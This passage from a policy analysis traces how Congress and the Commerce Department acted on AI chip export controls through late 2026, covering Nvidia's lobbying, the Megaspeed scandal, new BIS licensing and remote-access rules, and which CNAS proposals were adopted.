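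Nvidia also lobbied lawmakers' aides in private. Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026) summarises a Semafor report in which former aides described Nvidia's 2025 lobbying. They said the company had told them that locating its chips would require entirely new technology, that smugglers could easily fool it, and had warned them of security holes. One former aide said the committee had spent six months correcting what Nvidia had told other offices.

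If that account is right, CNAS and IAPS could have been most useful at this stage. Most aides have no engineering training, and they could have used the two groups' published, independent explanation of how location checks could work to question the company's claims. But there is no public account of an aide doing so, and Foster, a physicist who has designed computer chips, had little need for a think tank's explanation of the method.

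In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, led a lobbying campaign that removed the GAIN AI Act from the annual defence bill. The act would have given American buyers the chance to buy AI chips before companies could sell them to China. Eastland reported that Senator Jim Banks, who sponsored the act, later accused Nvidia of spending $5 million and hiring dozens of lobbyists to defeat it.

Nvidia failed to stop the Chip Security Act in committee, where nobody voted against it. But by then the bill gave companies more time, allowed alternatives to pings and no longer required a study of kill switches. It is hard to know how much Nvidia influenced these changes, since other firms wanted them too and some of the changes improved the bill.

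### Other reasons Congress acted

The House Select Committee on China traces the Chip Security Act to a different source, saying the bill responded to concerns raised by the committee's own report on DeepSeek, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House Panel Passes Chip Security Act to Curb Semiconductor Smuggling*. The committee had a reason to credit itself, but its claim is still stronger than CNAS's because its Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, and its senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, both sponsored the House bill from the first day. CNAS's work may have influenced the DeepSeek report, in which case the two explanations would partly overlap.

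Prosecutions explain the timing of the committee vote better than research does. Authorities arrested Supermicro's co-founder one week before the vote, and Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported that the case had given the bill new urgency. Two days before the vote, Banks and Warren cited the indictment when they asked Commerce to act (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). Moolenaar said in April that the $2.5 billion case could be the largest export violation in American history (House Select Committee on China, *Chairman Moolenaar’s Opening Statement*, 2026).

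An indictment is more useful to a politician than an estimate because it names people, products and sums of money, and comes from the government. The CNAS papers explained how such schemes worked before most of these cases became public, but once prosecutors had described smuggling in court papers, lawmakers did not need a think tank's research to know that it existed.

Two advocacy groups, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and FDD Action, also backed the Chip Security Act, and a third, Americans for Responsible Innovation, supported all three measures in the defence package. These groups could lobby for specific bills, which CNAS does not do. Their involvement makes CNAS's effect harder to isolate, since a think tank and a lobbying group can both contribute to a result that neither would have achieved alone.

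### The Megaspeed affair

A scandal gave the proposals their final push. In November 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged a relationship with Alice Huang (no relation), a former executive of the Singaporean cloud provider Megaspeed. US intelligence had reportedly identified her as a Chinese spy. Trump said Jensen Huang had told him he was unaware of this.

Megaspeed was already under investigation. Infobae, citing the New York Times, reported that the Justice Department had taken over the case from Commerce after a senior Nvidia executive contacted Commerce officials. According to Freedom Bunker's summary of other press reports, some Justice officials worried that the contact had tainted the inquiry. Commerce says it handled the case properly, and Megaspeed says it follows export law and will cooperate.

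Malaysian trade records show that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 Nvidia GB300 processors, worth about $787 million, in November 2025, five months after Nvidia says it cut the company off. Bloomberg also reported that the Megaspeed sales figure Nvidia had given the government was about 50,000 chips too low. These discrepancies matter more for export policy than the affair does, because they suggest a seller's own blacklist may not keep chips from a suspect buyer.

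The spying claim remains an allegation. China's foreign ministry called it unfounded, and the Wall Street Journal more cautiously described Alice Huang as a suspected intelligence source, who may not be a trained spy. In early December, Eastland still wrote of a "suspected" spy, and CBS News referred to a woman "believed to be" one. No correction or proof has emerged since.

Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November and returned eleven days later with Trump's help. Before he resigned, sponsors of all three chip bills had responded to the news by urging Congress to include the measures in the final defence bill. Hakeem Jeffries, the leading House Democrat, had promised to work for the Senate's chip provisions. Foster said the scandal had increased his colleagues' support for location checks.

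Democrats had just won control of both chambers, partly by campaigning against the AI industry and its data centres. The White House was also becoming more willing to negotiate and had added language to the AI Overwatch Act on Chinese access to chips in foreign data centres. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation said the bills' main hurdle was winning White House support, and that siding with Nvidia would now hurt Trump's team.

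Nvidia softened its position on 30 November, when it announced the tracking requirement for some foreign cloud providers. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reported that the company had also signalled openness to limits on exports to US adversaries. Three days later, Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* quoted Brendan Steinhauser, whose advocacy group favours tighter AI rules. He gave at least a couple of the measures up to a 65 percent chance of passing. Scott approved them that day.

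Lawmakers had written the Chip Security Act, 42 of them had voted for it in committee, and the Senate had put it in its defence package before news of the scandal broke. The scandal may well explain why the bill survived the final negotiations, the stage at which Nvidia and the White House had removed the GAIN AI Act a year earlier. The four CNAS papers cannot account for the difference, because all of them were available both times.

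## How the Commerce Department received the proposals

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was already asking about safeguards inside chips before CNAS published its proposals for them. When BIS tightened the chip rules in October 2023, it asked the public seven questions. The second, in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), was whether designers could stop AI chips from working together in the large numbers needed to train the most capable models. If they could, BIS might exempt chips with such a limit from the controls.

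### A question about chip design

BIS sketched one possible design in which up to 256 AI chips could exchange data freely within a group, but no more than 1 gigabyte a second could pass into or out of the group. Each device would prove that it belonged by signing messages with a secret key held in tamper-proof hardware.

Forty such groups would contain 10,240 chips, enough to train a frontier model at the time, but the connections between them would be very slow. A model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Sending a full set of updates from one group to another would take more than two minutes. Developers can compress the updates or exchange them less often, so the limit would make large training runs slower and harder but not impossible.

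CNAS released *Secure, Governable Chips* on 8 January 2024, less than three months after BIS had asked the question, so the report cannot have prompted it. BIS wanted replies by 18 December 2023, but the Semiconductor Industry Association (2024) submitted its comments on 17 January, so at least some respondents could have used the report. BIS may even have influenced CNAS, because the December 2024 CNAS paper describes a limit that closely resembles the BIS design, restricting how many chips can exchange data at high speed.

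CNAS researchers did respond to BIS, but on other subjects. *Comments on the Advanced Computing/Supercomputing IFR* (CNAS, February 2024) concentrates on export control strategy, enforcement and the definition of a data-centre chip. It asks BIS to group countries by the risk of AI chip diversion and to adopt the chip registry and random inspections from the 2023 smuggling paper. It also calls for one explicit strategy behind the separate rules on chips, chipmaking equipment, rented computing and AI models.

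The CNAS comment acknowledges that enforcement can do little in some areas. A frontier model needed thousands of chips, but a specialised model for writing code or predicting protein sequences needed only tens or hundreds. Developers could also train such models fairly cheaply on gaming cards, which the rules did not cover.

In *FLI Response to BIS*, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, argued for technical safeguards and announced its own project on on-chip governance. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) revised and clarified the October rules the following spring, in *Commerce Releases Clarifications of Export Control Rules* (2024). BIS is not known to have exempted chips with built-in limits, then or later.

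### The worldwide rule of January 2025

In its last week in office, the Biden administration tried a much broader approach. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* (2025) explains that the AI Diffusion Rule required a licence to export advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, with some exceptions. The rule also controlled the weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned) of the most advanced closed models.

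The exception for small orders covered up to about 1,700 chips, so the Malaysian order for 2,400 would have needed a licence application. BIS would then have seen the buyer's name before the chips left. The smuggler might have avoided this by splitting the order between two shell companies.

Exporters had 120 days to comply with most of the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advanced Compute Resources* (2025). On 13 May 2025, as that period was ending, the Trump administration announced that it was withdrawing the rule, as Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) reported. The rule remained in the regulations for another 18 months, but BIS never enforced it.

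The withdrawal weakened CNAS's plan to reward security features with easier licensing, because a firm that needs no licence to sell to Malaysia gains nothing from such a reward. The administration removed the broad controls and asked for no security features in return.

### Warning signs for sellers

BIS issued three guidance documents on the day it announced the withdrawal. One warned that companies may need a licence to supply chips or services for training AI models for military or intelligence users in China and certain other countries. Another covered Chinese-designed chips that had probably been made in breach of US rules, such as some of Huawei's Ascend chips. The third, on smuggling, listed signs that a buyer may be planning to divert chips.

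These signs include no online presence and an address typical of shell companies, according to Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash*. The company in the Malaysian case had a website and an email address, so it would not have shown the first sign. A seller who checked its physical address might have noticed a problem.

A list of warning signs also makes it harder for a seller who ignores one to claim later that nothing seemed wrong. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* describes how BIS uses the guidance to pass its own knowledge on to industry.

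The strength of the threat depends on the penalties for violations. That spring, Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, and Commerce Secretary Lutnick both said they wanted much higher penalties, especially for violations involving China, according to Mondaq's *US Export Controls on AI Diffusion Officially Paused*.

The guidance resembles CNAS's proposal for stronger checks by sellers, but it came out a month before the June 2025 paper. BIS had also issued similar lists to stop simpler chips from reaching Russia and Iran, so it had its own model. Grunewald and Fist went further by asking BIS to verify that companies carried out their plans.

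### The AI Action Plan

The White House's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, called for the government to explore location verification on advanced AI chips and for a new effort by Commerce and intelligence officials to enforce the chip controls. Both ideas had appeared in the CNAS paper the month before. However, members of Congress had already introduced the Chip Security Act, and much of the plan may have been written before the paper appeared.

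The plan's use of the word "explore" does not commit anyone to a result. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund reasonably cites the plan as evidence that Trump's officials want action on smuggling, but Commerce had still not required location checks by December 2026. Nvidia had by then required them for some foreign cloud companies.

According to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026), US officials had hidden tracking devices in some chip shipments to detect diversion. A hidden tracker needs no new firmware or cooperation from the buyer, so it suits an investigation of a suspicious order. It can't replace regular checks on every chip, because officials have to choose the shipments in advance and a smuggler who finds the device can remove it.

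### Selling the H200 to China

In December 2025, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved customers in China. The H200 is essentially an H100 with more and faster memory, and is far more powerful than the H20. The Bureau of Industry and Security put the decision into effect in January 2026 with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Officials would now judge applications for such chips case by case instead of presuming denial.

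Under the text in the Federal Register, sales to China must not take factory capacity away from American customers, and total shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the company ships for use in the United States. The Chinese buyer must also screen its own customers so that banned parties cannot use the chips remotely.

If Nvidia shipped a million H200s to American users, the cap would allow 500,000 to go to China. That is more than three times the number of chips that CNAS estimates smugglers brought into China in 2024. The Tech Portal describes the licensed shipments as limited, so actual sales may be far below the cap.

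In 2023, Fist and Grunewald wanted to keep the total number of controlled chips in China very low. If the government licenses hundreds of thousands of H200s, stopping 100,000 smuggled ones would do much less to limit China's computing power. Enforcement would still matter for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, such as the B200, and for keeping H200s from the Chinese military and other banned users.

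Buyers paid about 30 percent above the normal price for smuggled chips because they had no legal source. A company that can get a licence for H200s has little reason to pay extra, so smugglers would probably concentrate on Blackwell chips and on customers who cannot get a licence, who are also the customers that most worry the US government.

Location verification is less informative for chips licensed for export to China. A ping can show that a chip is outside China, but a licensed H200 is supposed to be inside the country. The method is also much too imprecise to tell whether the chip is with its approved owner or in a military laboratory across the city. BIS would need a record of which chip each buyer received and inspectors able to visit Chinese data centres. The need for records makes the registry from the 2023 paper more useful, but BIS has little power to secure the visits.

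The decision also gave Nvidia access to the Chinese market without requiring a new security module in the H200. CNAS had hoped to offer easier access to lower-risk Chinese customers in exchange for security features. The H200 conditions cover quantities, American supply and customer screening.

In *Selling AI Chips Won't Keep China Hooked on U.S. Technology*, CNAS researcher Janet Egan rejects the main argument for such sales, calling it an "illusion" that the United States can trap China in the American technology ecosystem by selling it chips. China's treatment of the H20 supports her view, because its government publicly cast doubt on the chip while paying for a domestic alternative. But Chinese developers preferred American chips when they could get them. Sales may slow the move to Huawei, but they are unlikely to prevent it if Beijing is determined.

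Egan objects to selling advanced chips to China, but she does not oppose chip exports in general. She and three CNAS colleagues called a federal programme to promote American AI abroad "ambitious and essential" in *Recommendations for Promoting American AI Abroad*.

### Licences for five more countries

BIS changed its policy again on 16 November 2026, when it released a rule that also formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule. The new rule took effect when the Federal Register published it three days later, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

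Sellers now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. According to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), the requirement also covers transfers within the five countries, and the Commerce Secretary can add more countries. A separate requirement covers the United Arab Emirates.

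In the Malaysian case, this would have required the seller to apply for a licence before shipping the 2,400 chips, and BIS could have checked the shell company first. The company would have needed another licence to pass the chips to someone else in Malaysia. It would not have asked for one before sending them to China, but officials would have known where the chips were supposed to be.

Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power* reports that BIS will judge applications case by case, considering how well the country enforces its own export controls and how closely it works with the agency. Under the rule, countries that tolerate evasion could also face import restrictions. The week before, Malaysia's trade minister had said that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS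 Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Such records could help BIS find a data centre that has imported far more chips than it runs.

Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy at the National Security Council under Biden, told ChinaTalk that Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia were among the world's eight largest importers of AI chips relative to the size of their economies. He welcomed the rule but expected smugglers to move to countries it doesn't cover, such as Nepal or Bhutan. A sudden order for thousands of chips from Nepal would at least be easier to notice than one from Singapore. BIS will also receive more licence applications, and it has few people to check them.

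The list of countries is the closest match between a CNAS request and a Commerce rule. In February 2024, CNAS researchers had asked for country groups based on the risk of AI chip diversion. BIS chose the five countries because of that risk.

### Limits on renting chips

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy the best American chips could rent time on them in a foreign data centre. ChinaTalk estimates that such rentals supplied two-fifths of China's AI computing power. BIS had also asked about rented computing in 2023, and CSET's *Comment on Advanced Computing Chips Rule* advised against controls on American cloud companies that serve Chinese customers. CSET was more concerned about data centres run by Chinese companies abroad, which the existing rules covered.

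Under the new rule, a seller needs a licence to supply chips to a data centre that it knows provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), a measure of how much computing a chip can do. This is equivalent to about 750 H100s. Data centres that share work count as one, so an operator can't avoid the limit by dividing its chips between connected buildings.

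A data centre that bought its chips earlier needs permission if it starts renting more than this amount to Chinese companies. Data centres already over the limit have 90 days to get a licence. Systems used only to recommend products or content are exempt, provided they are reported.

Sellers must also find out how the data centre checks its customers and who owns or controls them. If the data centre refuses to give enough information, BIS will presume that the seller knew about the restricted use, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). This directly addresses the problem that sellers had been better off knowing as little as possible.

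The limit would restrict a company that wants to train a frontier model on thousands of chips. For other work, a company appears able to avoid it by renting 700 H100s in each of ten unconnected data centres. The company would have trouble training one large model across all ten, but it could use the 7,000 chips to run finished models. According to the CNAS comment's figures, 700 chips are also more than enough to train many specialised models with military uses.

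BIS says an older rule already covered some of these arrangements, requiring a seller to get a licence if a Chinese company was paying for the chips indirectly or remotely using more than half of a data centre's computing power. Holland & Knight notes that BIS wants companies that broke this rule to report themselves. McGuire thinks officials could use the rule against Megaspeed. Companies that read it more narrowly will probably object that nobody had told them about BIS's interpretation.

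The rule's biggest gap is that it does not apply to data centres inside the United States, so McGuire expects Chinese customers to move their work from Malaysia to Northern Virginia. He says Commerce could close this gap under its existing powers.

### Chips made for Chinese designers

The third part of the rule concerns factories that make chips for other companies. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set stricter checks for them. A factory had to treat certain advanced chips as controlled AI chips unless it could show otherwise, for example because BIS had approved the designer. In April 2026, BIS (2026) postponed one of this rule's deadlines four days before the deadline arrived. McGuire says Commerce had not been enforcing the measure.

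The November rule gives factories fewer ways to show that a chip is not controlled. It also requires a licence to supply certain advanced chips if BIS has neither approved nor authorised the designer. The rule will cause problems for some legitimate companies, since designers based in Israel cannot qualify as "authorised" and need BIS approval first. McGuire says even a Chinese company that designs smartphone chips may now need a licence to have them made at TSMC.

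This had not been a main request in CNAS's four chip papers, but it may limit China's computing power more than some of the papers' proposals. TSMC made two to three million processor dies that ended up with Huawei, which a registry of Nvidia chips could not have prevented.

### Who wrote the rule

According to The Vanguard USA, BIS announced that Treasury and the NSC had ordered and drafted the rule. Commerce normally writes export rules itself. Julian Gewirtz, another former NSC official, told ChinaTalk that the announcement showed how little credibility Commerce had left, in Washington and elsewhere.

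CNAS's researchers had sent their requests to BIS, but other departments wrote the rule that came closest to meeting one of those requests, which makes CNAS's influence harder to trace. CNAS staff may have discussed the rule with officials at Treasury or the NSC, but there is no public record that they did.

Nvidia had lobbied against limits on remote access, according to The Tech Portal. The rule came out four days after Jensen Huang resigned, and ChinaTalk's host, Jordan Schneider, thinks the scandal helped release a text that had been stuck at Commerce. That is only his interpretation, but officials could hardly have written 132 pages in four days, so the scandal explains the rule's timing better than its content.

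The rule may not last. Gewirtz pointed out that Trump seemed barely aware of the rule on the day it came out and was about to visit China, whose leaders want the restrictions removed. The administration had already reversed its policy on the H20 and the H200.

### Megaspeed on the Entity List

BIS added Megaspeed to the Entity List a week later, on 23 November 2026, along with six linked companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. BIS will by default deny applications to sell them controlled goods, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). Megaspeed had bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips over two years.

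One of the six, Apex Enterprise Solutions, belongs to the Chinese technology company Alibaba. *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that Apex had lent money to Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, which pledged its entire business as security. Alibaba says Apex never diverted restricted chips and plans to challenge the listing. If the allegations are right, listing the lender makes sense, because a smuggler can replace a shell company in days but would have much more trouble finding another lender to finance billions of dollars of chips.

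BIS listed Megaspeed 17 months after Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. BIS had not added any company to the Entity List since October 2025, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026), and the government had also held off listing DeepSeek and the Chinese memory-chip maker CXMT. A gap of more than a year across all industries looks more like the result of a policy decision than of a staff shortage. In proposing more money and better intelligence, CNAS assumes that officials want to act on what they find.

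McGuire also criticised the listing. He said BIS had left out a provision that extends US rules to certain goods made abroad with American technology, so Megaspeed could still buy AI chips made outside the United States. He said the listing therefore had "ZERO effect", according to HeadTopics' *US-Sanktionen* (2026). That may be an overstatement, because the new licence requirements for Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand could cover many of the same chips. But BIS reviews those applications case by case, which is a weaker barrier than a presumption of denial.

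### CNAS's requests and what became of them

No official is known to have cited a CNAS paper as a reason for any of these measures. The February 2024 comment is the most likely to have influenced BIS directly, because BIS had asked for comments and CNAS responded with specific requests. But the rule on the five countries came 33 months later, after reporters and prosecutors had described smuggling through Southeast Asia in detail.

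The table therefore compares only what CNAS requested with what the executive branch had done by early December 2026. "Ignored" means no public response is known.

| What CNAS asked for | Outcome | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Country groups based on diversion risk (February 2024) | Adopted | BIS required licences for five countries and can add more |
| One strategy for all AI export controls (February 2024) | Partly adopted | One rule now covers chips, rented computing and factories, but BIS also licenses H200 sales to China |
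| Stronger checks by sellers (June 2025) | Partly adopted | BIS listed warning signs a month before the paper, and later required checks on data centres' customers |
| Reports to BIS when more than 100 chips move (June 2025) | Partly adopted | Many transfers within the five countries need a licence, but there is no general duty to report |
| More help from intelligence agencies (June 2025) | Partly adopted | The AI Action Plan called for joint work with Commerce, with no published results |
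| Licensing incentives for location verification (December 2024) | Left to Congress | The AI Action Plan only told officials to explore the technology |
| A chip registry and random inspections (October 2023) | Left to Congress | The Chip Security Act would let Commerce keep a registry and accept periodic audits |
| Better market access for secure chips (January 2024) | Left to Congress | BIS opened the Chinese market to the H200 without requiring new security hardware |
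| A working group on chip security led by NIST (January 2024) | Ignored | No executive order is known |
| A public prize for finding flaws in chip security (January 2024) | Ignored | No such prize is known |
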